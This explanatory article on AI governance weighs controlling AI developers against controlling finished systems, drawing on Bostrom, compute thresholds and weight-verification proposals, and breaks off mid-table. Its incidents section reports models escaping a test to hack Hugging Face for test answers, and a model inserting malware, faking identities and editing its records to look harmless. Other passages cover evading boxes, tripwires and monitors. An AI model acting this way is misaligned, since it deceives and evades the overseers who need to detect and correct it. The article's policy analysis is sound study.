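# Controlling AI developers before AGI is built, and how that differs from controlling a finished system

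## The two control problems

Keeping advanced artificial intelligence (AI) under human control involves two problems. The first is how to keep a machine that already exists from acting against people's wishes. System control is the set of technical and physical means for doing this, such as training the machine well, confining it, watching it or switching it off. The second is how a society can govern the companies, laboratories and states that are able to build such a machine, before any of them does. Developer control is the set of rules, checks and penalties for doing this, and making them work is sometimes called the second AI control problem.

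System control restrains the AI itself, as when an engineer builds a shutdown switch into a model. Developer control restrains the people building the AI, as when an inspector checks whether a company is secretly training a larger model than the law allows. A law that requires the company to install a shutdown switch combines the two, and either the law or the switch can fail while the other works.

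The usual dividing line between "before" and "after" is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Superintelligence is the level beyond AGI, where AI is far more capable than people in nearly every domain.

### What it takes to build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. To build one, a developer needs money, specialised chips, data, algorithms (the methods by which the model learns) and staff who know how to combine them. During training, thousands of chips in data centres work together for weeks or months to process huge amounts of text, code and other material. A program repeatedly adjusts the billions of numbers inside the model so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of the material. Further training teaches the model to reason through problems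 and follow instructions. The result is a file of these numbers, which are called the model weights.

Inference is running the finished model to answer questions or do work. It also needs chips, but running one copy takes far fewer than training did, and the same model file can be used to run thousands of copies at once. Anyone who gets the file and enough chips can run the model without paying to train it.

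Each input gives outsiders some control over AI developers, though some inputs are much easier to control than others. Chips are physical goods, so a government can record who buys them or block their export. A big training run also needs a great deal of money and electricity, so investors and power companies tend to know about it early. Skilled staff are few, and they can refuse work, resign or report what they have seen. Data is harder to control, since much of it is public and copying it costs almost nothing. Algorithms are probably the hardest to control because they are ideas, which spread through published papers and people who change jobs.

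The inputs also multiply one another. *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a Russian account of an essay by Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind on what follows AGI, reports his estimate that effective compute has grown at least tenfold a year for a decade. Effective compute counts both the power of the chips and the efficiency of the methods. Each year, better chips multiply the computing power a dollar buys by about 1.5, and better training algorithms contribute a factor of 3 to 6. Together that makes 4.5 to 9, and rising investment supplies the rest. A rule that restricted only chip purchases would not stop the growth from algorithms. Genewein also names natural brakes on growth, including a shortage of good data and the limits of physical infrastructure.

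### Bostrom's two agency problems

The best-known account of how governing people differs from governing a machine is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom starts from the principal-agent problem in economics, which arises whenever one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) to act for it. A summary of the relevant chapter at IEET, a technology-ethics institute, gives the example of a buyer who hires someone to view houses and negotiate the price. The agent wants the fee more than the right house, and the buyer cannot see how hard the agent looked. Shareholders have the same problem with managers, so they pay them in company stock and set up oversight.

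A project to build superintelligence faces two principal-agent problems. In the first, a sponsor, such as an investor or a government, pays scientists and programmers who may not act in the sponsor's interest. Bostrom considers this a familiar problem with known remedies, including background checks on key staff, a record of every change to the code, and independent monitors. These cost money and slow the work, and he warns that a project in a close race may skimp on them. The second problem arises later, when the project is the principal and the superintelligence it has built is the agent. Bostrom reserves the name "the control problem" for this one because he thinks it needs new techniques.

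The word "agent" fits AI systems more literally now than it did in 2014, because some models take actions as well as producing text. In a law review article, Kolt (2026) treats OpenAI's release of Operator in January 2025 as a turning point. Operator typed, clicked and scrolled in a web browser to order groceries or book flights.

People usually test whether an agent is reliable by trying it on small jobs first. Bostrom argues that this fails with a machine that can plan strategically, since it could behave well while observed and differently once free. That leaves capability control, which limits what the system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. The IEET summary describes four kinds of capability control, and Bostrom finds a weakness in each.

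- Boxing cuts the system off from the outside world, but human gatekeepers remain, and the system may trick them into letting it out.
- Incentives reward the system for cooperating, but it may doubt that its keepers will go on paying.
- Stunting, for instance with slow hardware, can leave the system too dull to be useful or still clever enough to get round the limits.
- Tripwires shut the project down at signs of danger, but a clever system may subvert them, and developers who tire of the stoppages may undermine them.

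Developers' impatience is a human failing that improving the machine does not remove. Bostrom insists that whatever control method a project uses must be in place before the system becomes superintelligent, because afterwards the system may be too strong to restrain.

Some economists doubt that controlling the machine is such a special problem. Robin Hanson argues that one prominent account of AI catastrophe, by the researcher Paul Christiano, is essentially an agency problem. The account would then imply enormous "agency rents", the economists' measure of what the principal loses, and Hanson thinks the research on agency is strong evidence against losses that large (*What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*). He also holds that people trust their neighbours more because they share institutions than because they share values, and that the same could be true of AIs (*Superintelligence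 13*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter). Bostrom's answer to such proposals is that legal and economic penalties presuppose a balance of power, so they do not restrain an agent that is already stronger than whoever enforces them. The disagreement is therefore largely about how powerful the machine would be relative to everyone else, and economic models built on human agents cannot settle that.

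Bostrom's numbering can cause confusion because the label "second AI control problem" reverses it. His first principal–agent problem is the human one, and his second is controlling the machine. The "second AI control problem" is controlling the machine's possible makers, with control of the machine itself as the first.

### From one sponsor to every developer

Bostrom's human problem involves one sponsor, one project and some kind of contract between them. Developer control widens it to a whole society on one side and everyone who could build a dangerous system on the other. An endnote in *Superintelligence* partly widens the problem by describing a longer chain. Voters elect a candidate who promises a particular kind of AI, the candidate instructs a government department, the department hires a consortium, and a laboratory director worries that a technician might slip something into the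 code. Anyone along this chain may depart from the wishes of the people before them.

Still, someone elected, appointed or hired everyone in that chain, whereas nobody hired the AI companies on the public's behalf. The companies answer mainly to investors and customers, voters cannot dismiss their managers, and much of the public may not want them to build AGI at all. The public has no contract with them, so it has to rely on law. Law between states is weak because no higher authority can reliably enforce it, which leaves states with agreements and pressure.

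When many developers are building AI, one project's success in controlling its own system does little to control the others. The guide *Superintelligence 13* points out that boxing, stunting and tripwires mostly hold a system back, so an unrestrained AI may overtake it as soon as another developer is less careful. A political scientist who commented on the guide objected to how often its readers wrote "we". The commenter argued that politics always includes a "them", such as states that can hire technical talent, or rival security agencies within one country that keep secrets from each other and compete for funds.

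Rivalry can also damage system control directly. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) describes a race in which developers spend less on safety research, refuse to delay to install and test control methods, and pass over methods that use a lot of computing power or hamper performance. Developers might therefore have the technical means to control a system and not use them.

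Even a perfectly obedient system can endanger other people if its owner is reckless. The scientist Michael Nielsen argues that the fundamental risk from superintelligence is the power it confers, including easier routes to dangerous technologies, whether or not the machine escapes its makers. He notes that people who find a rogue machine implausible often dismiss the whole risk for that reason.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They say that any statement about control has to specify who has it and at what level. In their account, a controller must be able to set and revise goals. It also needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and a wide enough range of responses to deal with obstacles. The goals of its subordinate parts must not conflict with those of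 the whole.

To control AI developers, a government has to find out what they are doing, judge whether it is dangerous and be able to stop it. This is demanding, and the government has to do it through officials, companies and allies with interests of their own. A government with excellent inspectors but no legal power to halt a project meets only some of these requirements.

### Making development safer, slowing it, forbidding some of it

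People who favour developer control have different aims. The mildest is to make development safer while it continues, through tests before release, better protection of model weights against theft, or more research on system control. Bostrom and colleagues have a similar aim when they judge a policy by how much effort, adjusted for quality, would go into safety under it.

A stronger aim is to slow development. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz sees a substantial chance that developers will build superintelligence in 2027, knows of no plan that would make this likely to go well, and concludes that the world needs more time. He also reports that Christiano now calls for a pause until security and alignment (getting a system's goals to match what people intend) are in a much better state.

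The strongest aim is to forbid some systems altogether. The essay *Keep the Future Human* argues that, on the present course, AGI will undermine society, escape human control and lead to a superintelligence that nobody controls. For someone who accepts this argument, safety tests during development make the approach to AGI more orderly but don't prevent these outcomes.

How to judge a proposal's success depends on its aim. A safety rule can do some good even if a few developers ignore it, since each project that complies becomes less dangerous. The value of a slowdown depends on how people use the extra time, and it may backfire if only the careful developers slow down. A ban on superintelligence has to stop everyone who could build it, because one finished system could defeat the ban's purpose.

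Delay also has a downside. Bostrom and colleagues observe that superintelligence might bring technology that frees people from ageing, so those who care greatly about their own survival have reason to want it built within their lifetimes. Reasonable people who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about a pause, though this argument does not show that haste is right.

### What "before AGI" can mean in December 2026

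Developer control is meant to take effect before AGI exists, but industry leaders disagree about whether it already does. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, also said that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test, and no test is generally accepted. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects AGI in 2028 or 2029. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026) reports that he thinks continuous learning, better memory and more consistency are still missing, among other things.

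The models are very strong but oddly uneven. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He made the proof with the company's model Claude. Inc. Russia reports that the original proof ran to more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and that it passed all the main tests in independent technical checks by Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Yet *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), from the Chinese outlet Huxiu, describes an AI that ran a small shop in San Francisco, where it fell behind on the rent, granted leave too freely and lost $62,000 in four months. According to the same article, Astra can work alone on tasks for 12 hours if a 50% success rate is good enough, but for only 70 minutes if the rate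 must be 80%.

Whether this amounts to AGI depends on the definition, and the main ones measure different things:

- **Economic value.** OpenAI's definition turns on whether AI can do most economically valuable work better than people. Anthropic, by Huxiu's account, looks instead at how far AI speeds up research.
- **Depth and breadth.** Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" grades how well a system performs and over how wide a range. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reported in June, before Astra, that no public system had reached "Competent AGI", the level closest to most earlier uses of the term.
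- **The educated adult.** Dan Hendrycks and colleagues ask whether an AI matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts. Their test covers ten mental domains. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives scores of 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5, both now old models.
- **Learning efficiency.** For the researcher François Chollet, skill that a developer can buy with enough training data is no proof of intelligence. What counts is how efficiently a system learns something new. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in this spirit, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests, according to the AGI Society. The test's organisers warn that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

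According to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that AGI arrived with the first large language models, because a system that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick requires AGI to match most human experts on most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer, and says Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" there.

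AGI is too loosely defined to be a good trigger for a law. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* classes it as a contested concept, one whose rival users exploit the dispute in their own favour. A developer facing a ban on "AGI" would have a strong reason to do the same. OpenAI and Microsoft's contract once contained a clause that depended on the arrival of AGI, but Huxiu reports that a fixed term has replaced it. Regulators face the same problem with the word, so most proposals rely on measurable thresholds.

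For developer control, "before AGI" should mean before any developer has trained a system that people might be unable to restrain, whatever its makers call it. If Brockman is right that AGI is already here, the task becomes controlling the development of the stronger systems that come next, while Hassabis's estimate would leave two or three years before AGI arrives.

Public releases are an unreliable guide to how much of that time is left. Within days of the AGI claims about Astra, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society notes that the proof came from an internal model more capable than Astra, and that OpenAI used Astra only to formalise and verify the result. If an authority waits for a product launch, the system it meant to prevent may already have been running inside a company for months.

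## Is it easier to control developers than a finished system?

Nobody can test this question directly, because no government has yet tried to stop every developer from building a superintelligence, and nobody has had to restrain one. The claim that developers are the easier target therefore rests on argument, with evidence for some of the steps. "Easier" here means more likely to hold for the same money, skill and political effort. The argument has five premises:

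1. The government of a large state is stronger than any AI company, while a superintelligence might be stronger than every government.
2. Developers respond to law, money and punishment, and a finished system may not.
3. Building a dangerous system takes large and conspicuous resources, while copying or running one takes little.
4. Governments can correct most mistakes in developer control while no dangerous system exists, but one serious mistake with a finished system may be permanent.
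5. Developer control can hold for every capable developer, for as long as the danger lasts.

If all five are true, a society has a better chance of preventing a dangerous system than of restraining one. The first four are fairly well supported, with exceptions, but the fifth is much less so.

### The two targets compared

| | AI developer, before a dangerous system exists | Finished system |
|---|---|---|
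| Ability relative to the controller | Weaker than a large state, unless the developer is one | Possibly stronger than everyone |
| Response to punishment | Owners fear losses and staff fear prison | Retraining can change its conduct; threats may not |
| Visibility | Big data centres are conspicuous, plans and methods are not | Its makers can read every number in it but understand few of them |
| Ease of copying | Skilled teams and data centres take years to duplicate | A file that copies in hours or less |
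| Speed | A training run takes weeks or months | Acts in seconds, day and night |
| Existing law | Company law, export controls and criminal law apply | Law reaches its owner or operator |
| Undoing a mistake | Often possible, at a cost | Perhaps impossible once copies have spread |

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), by the economist Joshua Gans, gives a formal version of the point about strength. It uses a "jungle" model, in which a stronger party can simply take what a weaker one holds. Someone who switches on an AI has a control problem if three conditions hold:

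- The person and the AI have different interests.
- The AI's goal calls for more resources than are held by everyone who is no stronger than that person.
- The AI's power, s_A, is greater than the person's power, s.

The person then loses everything to the AI. A government and an AI company certainly have different interests, but the condition on power isn't met, because the government can seize the company's data centres but not vice versa.

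That advantage may not last. *Aligning the aligners*, an essay on the motives of whoever ends up in charge of advanced AI, warns that the legal system cannot be trusted to constrain a person who controls a superintelligence. A company stops being weaker than the state once it owns the kind of system that developer control was meant to prevent. A state that builds AI itself already has no stronger authority above it, so the advantage applies mainly to controlling private developers.

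Governments can also withhold resources that companies need. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes barring any company that rejects the safety rules from accumulating the chips for a frontier training run. Only a few companies can carry out such runs, each once or twice a year, so an authority has few cases to monitor. Fines are weaker because a company that expects AGI to make it the richest firm in history may treat almost any fine as a business expense.

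Threatening a machine achieves little unless the threat affects its goal. Its makers can retrain it, which is more powerful than a threat, but only while they still hold it. Similarly, an off-switch works only while people control it, and Gans notes that an AI with a goal has a reason to remove that control. One suggested remedy is an AI that serves a person's interests and treats that person's attempt to switch it off as a sign of what those interests are.

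Several incidents in the summer of 2026 show how developers and finished systems differ in visibility, speed and legal position. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* recounts how OpenAI models escaped from a test and spent a weekend hacking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the test answers. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a model tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities to win over one of the project's maintainers, and when someone pointed out the malware, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The testers took at least several days to notice each incident, and sometimes weeks or months. Some of these acts would probably be federal crimes if a person had committed them, but a model can't be tried in court.

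These incidents are weaker evidence about whether people can ultimately keep control. They happened during tests of hacking ability, on versions without the usual safeguards, and in some cases the models had internet access only because an outside tester gave it to them by mistake. CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* also reports that the attempts to get the malicious code approved failed, and that one Anthropic model stopped on its own when it recognised it was on the live internet.

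Detection may get worse. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

Outsiders can watch a developer's buildings much more easily than they can see what the company is doing inside them. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), a frontier-scale data centre uses too much power and covers too much ground to hide, although new methods that spread training over many small sites could change this.

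### Training takes thousands of chips, running takes a few

The best technical reason for acting early is the difference in scale between making a model and using it. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. The same model can then run on a single cluster of only a few GPUs. The weights of the largest openly published models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold such a model.

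Suppose a country has 10 million AI chips and its government can account for 99.9% of them. The 10,000 missing chips would be enough for one training run at the bottom of Barnett's range, and only if someone could gather or link them without being noticed. The same chips, divided into clusters of 16, could run a finished model in 625 separate places. A government that cannot account for one chip in a thousand could probably still enforce a limit on training, but it could not enforce a ban on running a particular model.

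Barnett bases a plan for restraint on this difference. States would ban training runs above a compute threshold and move all large clusters into monitored data centres, but people could keep using existing models. The plan depends on nobody having yet trained a "catastrophically dangerous" model. Barnett uses that phrase for any model that can cause catastrophic harm directly, can substantially help to develop one that does, or could be modified to do either. A model that is harmless in conversation but good at AI research could therefore qualify.

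If such a model existed, the authorities would have to control inference as well. They could look for forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons, or check that chips run only approved models. Both methods would have to cover even small clusters, so they would affect universities, hospitals and small firms that have never trained a frontier model. A limit on training directly affects only a handful of companies. Barnett thinks that containing a dangerous model this way may be prohibitively difficult, and that not training it would be far less burdensome.

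However, the line between training and inference is blurring. *Beyond Training* (2026) says that compute governance, which regulates AI by controlling computing power, currently applies almost entirely to training. Yet developers can now improve a finished model's results by letting it reason for longer or by sampling many answers, sometimes using as much compute as a small training run. They can also compress models to run on consumer hardware. The paper concludes that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that monitors can currently tell training from inference by their patterns of computation, but that these patterns may converge.

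Some of these changes would make a finished system easier to control, and others would make it harder. If a model is dangerous only when it reasons for a very long time on thousands of chips, misusing it takes a large cluster, which inspectors may already be watching. But controlling inference is nearly impossible if a compressed model is dangerous on a single desktop machine, and control then depends on what developers train. Barnett accepts that the sharp contrast between controlling developers and controlling a finished system reflects how AI is built now and may weaken.

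### Nobody can prove that a model is gone

A government that discovered a dangerous model might order the developer to delete it. Even if the developer obeyed, other countries would have no way to be sure that it had. Barnett calls verifiably deleting model weights an unsolved problem.

Ordinary training leaves many copies of a model's weights, even if nobody meant to keep a spare, because developers spread instances across different chips and save numerous checkpoints, which are snapshots of the unfinished model. Tamper-proof logs of training would help but would not be enough, because someone could still extract weights through a side channel, for example by measuring the signals a chip gives off as it works. The developer itself might take a copy, and it has far better access than an outside thief. If surveillance begins only when the authorities learn of the model, it may be too late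 to catch copies that have already been taken.

Arms control is easier in this respect, because a state that cuts up a missile in front of inspectors has one missile fewer. A company that wipes a disk in front of inspectors would still have to show that no other copy of its contents exists anywhere, and an honest company is no better able to show this than a dishonest one.

Inspectors might do better to prove that the weights never left the building. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the most promising approach is to keep a model's weights in a small number of monitored places, with security strong enough to withstand the developer's own staff. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose putting devices on every data cable into and out of a data centre to compute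 hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if the data changes. An auditor could later demand the original data behind any fingerprint and have a secure facility check it. A separate gateway device would remove hidden signals, such as messages encoded in the timing of data packets.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost only about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. But the method covers just the tapped wires, so guards would still have to stop people from carrying drives out. It also has to be in place before training starts, so even the best answer to the deletion problem depends on controlling the developer in advance.

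Deletion is one of several steps that are hard to reverse. Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the option of restraining AI and grades how reversible each one is. Developing a catastrophically dangerous model, releasing one, and releasing a model that can survive and spread without human help are all "almost impossible" to reverse. A report from the research organisation RAND explores responding to that last case by shutting down the global internet, or by setting off electromagnetic pulses at high altitude to disable electronics. Barnett doubts that even these would be enough, since some data centres have shielding.

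By contrast, Barnett considers weak enforcement, corporate lobbying, tampering with chip monitors and states' refusal of inspections to be reversible. This partly supports the premise that governments can correct mistakes in controlling developers. But Barnett considers losing track of chips difficult to reverse, and algorithmic progress that lowers the compute needed for a given capability almost impossible to reverse. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt.

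### The case that superintelligence cannot be controlled

Some researchers think a superintelligence cannot be controlled, no matter how early the work starts. If they are right, the only option is to control the developers who might build one.

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that nobody has proved the control problem solvable, though computer scientists normally check this before spending years on a problem. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, defines the problem as how humanity can stay safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence. Exact obedience would not solve it, because people give ambiguous and conflicting orders. In a *Nautilus* article, Tam Hunt and Yampolskiy argue that to control a superintelligence, people would have to explain its choices, predict them and verify that the explanations and predictions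 are right. But anyone who could predict exactly how it would reach its goals would have to be as intelligent as it is. Switching the system off would not work either, because it would exist in many copies and would have prepared for the attempt.

People may still be able to control a system they cannot predict, because they can sometimes limit what it does without foreseeing what it will do. For example, someone who cannot predict a chess program's next move can still be certain that it will be legal, because the program allows only legal moves. Such limits are much harder to write for a system that acts in the open world, where there is no list of legal moves.

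*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) reaches a similar conclusion from the theory of computation. Suppose a procedure could examine any program and correctly determine whether running it would harm people. For any program P, one could write a new program that first runs P in a sealed simulation and then does something harmful. The new program does harm only if P eventually finishes. Checking the new program would therefore determine whether P finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

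The proof rules out a perfect checker for all programs, but engineers can still check a particular program that they have designed to be checkable. Yampolskiy gives the example of a simple noughts-and-crosses program, which people can verify completely. The same theorem applies to aircraft software, and engineers deal with it by writing programs they can analyse. AI developers could likewise refuse to run anything they cannot verify, though today this would mean giving up the most capable models.

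Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, makes a wider case in *Control Inversion* (2025), which argues that superintelligent agents would take power away from the people who build them. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, a newsletter written by a member of Anthropic's staff, describes the paper as gesturing at some of the hardest parts of AI safety. Aguirre says that meaningful control requires people to be able to understand the system, change its goals, set bounds on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Three arguments then suggest that people could not do this with a superintelligence:

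- Control sets people against an opponent that is faster and better at strategy, so they eventually lose whatever restrictions they start with.
- Even if the system's goals matched theirs perfectly, the gap in speed and complexity would make their control nominal. Aguirre imagines a chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth of the speed of the company. In one week of the executive's life, the company gets through almost a year of work.
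- Developers are racing one another and have commercial reasons to hand over more and more decisions, so they will not put strong controls in place.

The first two are about the machine, but the third is about developers, and rules that slow the race could weaken it. Aguirre also admits that controlled superintelligence might be possible in theory. Developers would use formally verified systems, which are mathematically proven to meet their specifications, and extend the systems' abilities very gradually. This would require an almost complete reversal of the industry's current priorities.

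The evidence does not establish that control is impossible. Yampolskiy quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, who objected that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every possible mind, so one counterexample would refute it. Yudkowsky thought it more likely that the problem can be solved but that nobody will solve it in time.

Yampolskiy's conclusions also depend on his choice to analyze the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and to treat anything less than 100% safety as insufficient. Developer control would fail that test too, since no law has ever achieved perfect compliance. If both kinds of control are held to the same standard, as a fair comparison requires, the uncontrollability arguments are good reason to expect system control to become less reliable as the gap in ability between the system and people grows, but they don't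 establish at what point it fails. They have little bearing on systems that are roughly as able as people.

### The case that machines are easier to control than people

The researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose make a serious case for the opposing view, that AI is easy to control. They compare what a developer is allowed to do to a model with what anyone is allowed to do to a person.

An employer can instruct and pay an employee, but cannot read their thoughts or rewrite their memory. A developer can do the equivalent to a model. The developer controls all of the model's inputs, including its training data, and chooses which behaviour training reinforces. It can run the model through millions of invented situations and restore it to the same state after each one, which no psychologist can do with a human subject. It can also change the numbers inside the model directly. A successful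 correction works on every copy at once, and the model has no legal right to refuse. Research on controlling AI should therefore advance much faster than research on controlling people ever has.

Supporters extend this to superhuman systems. Each generation of controllable AI could help people control the next, so control might keep up with ability indefinitely. Critics reply that every generation would have to pass control on intact. If each of ten generations had a 95% chance of doing so, and failures were independent and permanent, control would last through all ten only about 60% of the time. Developers who noticed and repaired failures would do better. A system that hid its failures would make repair harder, which is why the decline in monitorability matters.

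Much of the argument is right for today's models, which developers do retrain and test in ways that would be illegal or impossible with people. But it is weak as an argument against controlling developers, because all these powers belong to the developer. Even if OpenAI can inspect and retrain its model at will, that gives the public no control over OpenAI. A perfectly controllable model could even concentrate power in very few hands.

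In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Steven Byrnes remains pessimistic because of competition and failures of coordination, even if controlling AI has an easy technical solution.

In some ways, however, developers are harder to control than a finished system. Their staff and shareholders have rights to property, privacy, speech and a fair hearing, and a decent government cannot test its rules on them a million times. Companies can also lobby, go to court or move abroad. Developers are manageable for now because they are few, their equipment is large and they are weaker than the state.

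### Every developer, for as long as the danger lasts

Developer control has to work on everyone who could build a dangerous system. Suppose ten developers each have a 1% chance per year of getting past the controls. The chance that none succeeds is about 90% over one year (0.99 to the power of 10), but only about 37% over ten years (0.99 to the power of 100). To keep it at 90% for a decade, each developer's yearly chance of success would have to fall to about 0.1%. These figures assume the developers act independently, but one breach would probably tempt other developers to try. The number of developers to watch is also likely to rise as the compute needed for a given capability falls.

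Controlling finished systems has the same weakness, since every dangerous system needs restraining, and Yampolskiy notes that several AIs are harder to make safe than one. But once somebody discovers a reliable way to control AI, they can publish it for every developer to use, whereas a government enforcing a law has to keep paying inspectors and winning political support for them.

Governments must also decide when to act without knowing exactly what they are trying to prevent. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out that developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, or even after they have released it. Barnett finds no clear point of no return and recommends acting early. Early action will sometimes stop projects that would have been harmless. Testing a finished model avoids that error, but if the model is catastrophically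 dangerous, copies of it already exist.

### If the danger is overstated

All of this assumes that advanced AI could escape human control and do great harm. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales examines whether humanity would lose power if AI systems gained it. Bales defines power roughly as anything, such as money, that helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of goal. An AI might gain some power while people kept most of theirs, and Bales thinks more work is needed to show that radical disempowerment is likely. Bales also leaves open whether some forms of disempowerment might be desirable, which matters to anyone who would be content with a benevolent system that nobody controls.

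If the danger is small, the case for strict limits on training largely disappears, because the limits would be just as burdensome but would prevent little harm. But Bales does not show that the danger is small. An unproved risk can still justify precautions that impose little burden, and Barnett's immediate recommendations, such as tracking chips and requiring companies to report what their models can do, are much less burdensome than a ban. Doubt about the danger is therefore a stronger objection to a long ban than to these measures.

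### When each side is right

Developers are easier to control than a finished system while frontier training still needs thousands of chips, few organisations can do it, the main states are willing to restrain their own projects, and nobody has yet trained a catastrophically dangerous model. The last condition matters most because once such a model exists, the authorities have to look for a file rather than a large, slow and visible training project.

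Controlling a finished system is easier if AI stays close enough to human ability for its makers to test and correct it, and if the methods are cheap enough for every developer to adopt. It may also be the only practical choice if states cannot agree on limits, or if training becomes so cheap that thousands of groups can do it. But both kinds of control could then be failing, so calling one easier may not mean much.

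If Yampolskiy is right that superintelligence can never be controlled, controlling developers is more necessary and also much harder. Limits on developers would have to last as long as anyone is able to build such a system, rather than only until researchers learn to control it. Holding every developer to the rules for decades is the part of developer control least likely to succeed.

Controlling developers and controlling finished systems depend on each other. Research on system control can shorten how long limits on developers have to hold, and it gives an authority some basis for deciding when a project may go ahead. Limits on developers give researchers more time and can require every company to use a safety method that a competitor would otherwise skip. System control is also needed for the models that the rules allow, including any that prove more dangerous than expected.

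If oversight of the developer and controls on its system each had a 10% chance of failing, and the failures were independent, both would fail 1% of the time. The real figure would probably be higher, because a company that deceives its inspectors is also likely to neglect the controls on its system.

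## Deciding which AI projects to control

Rules for AI developers have to specify which projects they cover. Many groups train AI models, but few could build anything dangerous enough to justify inspection. An authority needs to identify those few, ideally before they begin training, using a test that someone other than the developer can check.

How exact the test must be depends on the control it triggers. The chapter *How to not build AGI* in Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* separates AI that governments should prohibit from AI that they should manage. A prohibition needs a precise definition, whereas management can work with a less precise one if a strong agency exists to settle unclear cases. Several proposals therefore set a low threshold for reporting or licensing a project and a much higher one for banning it. An error at the reporting threshold may create some paperwork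 for a harmless company, but an error at the ban threshold could stop a useful project or let a catastrophic one go ahead.

### Total training compute

Most current rules rely on total training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into making a model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that compute is useful because it grows with both model size and the amount of training data, combining them in a single number that developers can estimate fairly easily. They can estimate it before training starts because they have to reserve the chips in advance.

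One way to estimate it is from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed and U is the share of that speed the developer achieves. An Nvidia H100 peaks at 989 trillion operations a second. At about 40% utilisation, that gives 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A run of 10^26 FLOP then takes 289 days on 10,000 chips, or 29 days on 100,000. At 50% utilisation, which the Commission assumes in its own examples, 10,000 chips would take 234 days.

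The other way is to estimate compute from the model itself. For many large language models, compute is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, in the training data. Meta's Llama 3 405B has 405 billion parameters. The German trade article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports an Austrian regulator's estimate that training it took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which by this formula implies nearly 16 trillion tokens. An inspector with access to both the chip records and the model can compare the two estimates, so a dishonest developer would have to falsify both consistently.

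The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has exceeded this threshold or will exceed it. Estimates may be off by 30%, so a developer that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could be slightly over the threshold.

California's threshold is ten times higher than Europe's. Its law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. New York uses the same figure in the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026 and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Llama 3 405B took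 nearly four times as many operations to train as the European threshold, but well under the American ones.

Proposed treaties differ even more. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four that specify thresholds: *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), *A Narrow Path*, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

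| Law or proposal | Total training compute | Time on 10,000 H100s |
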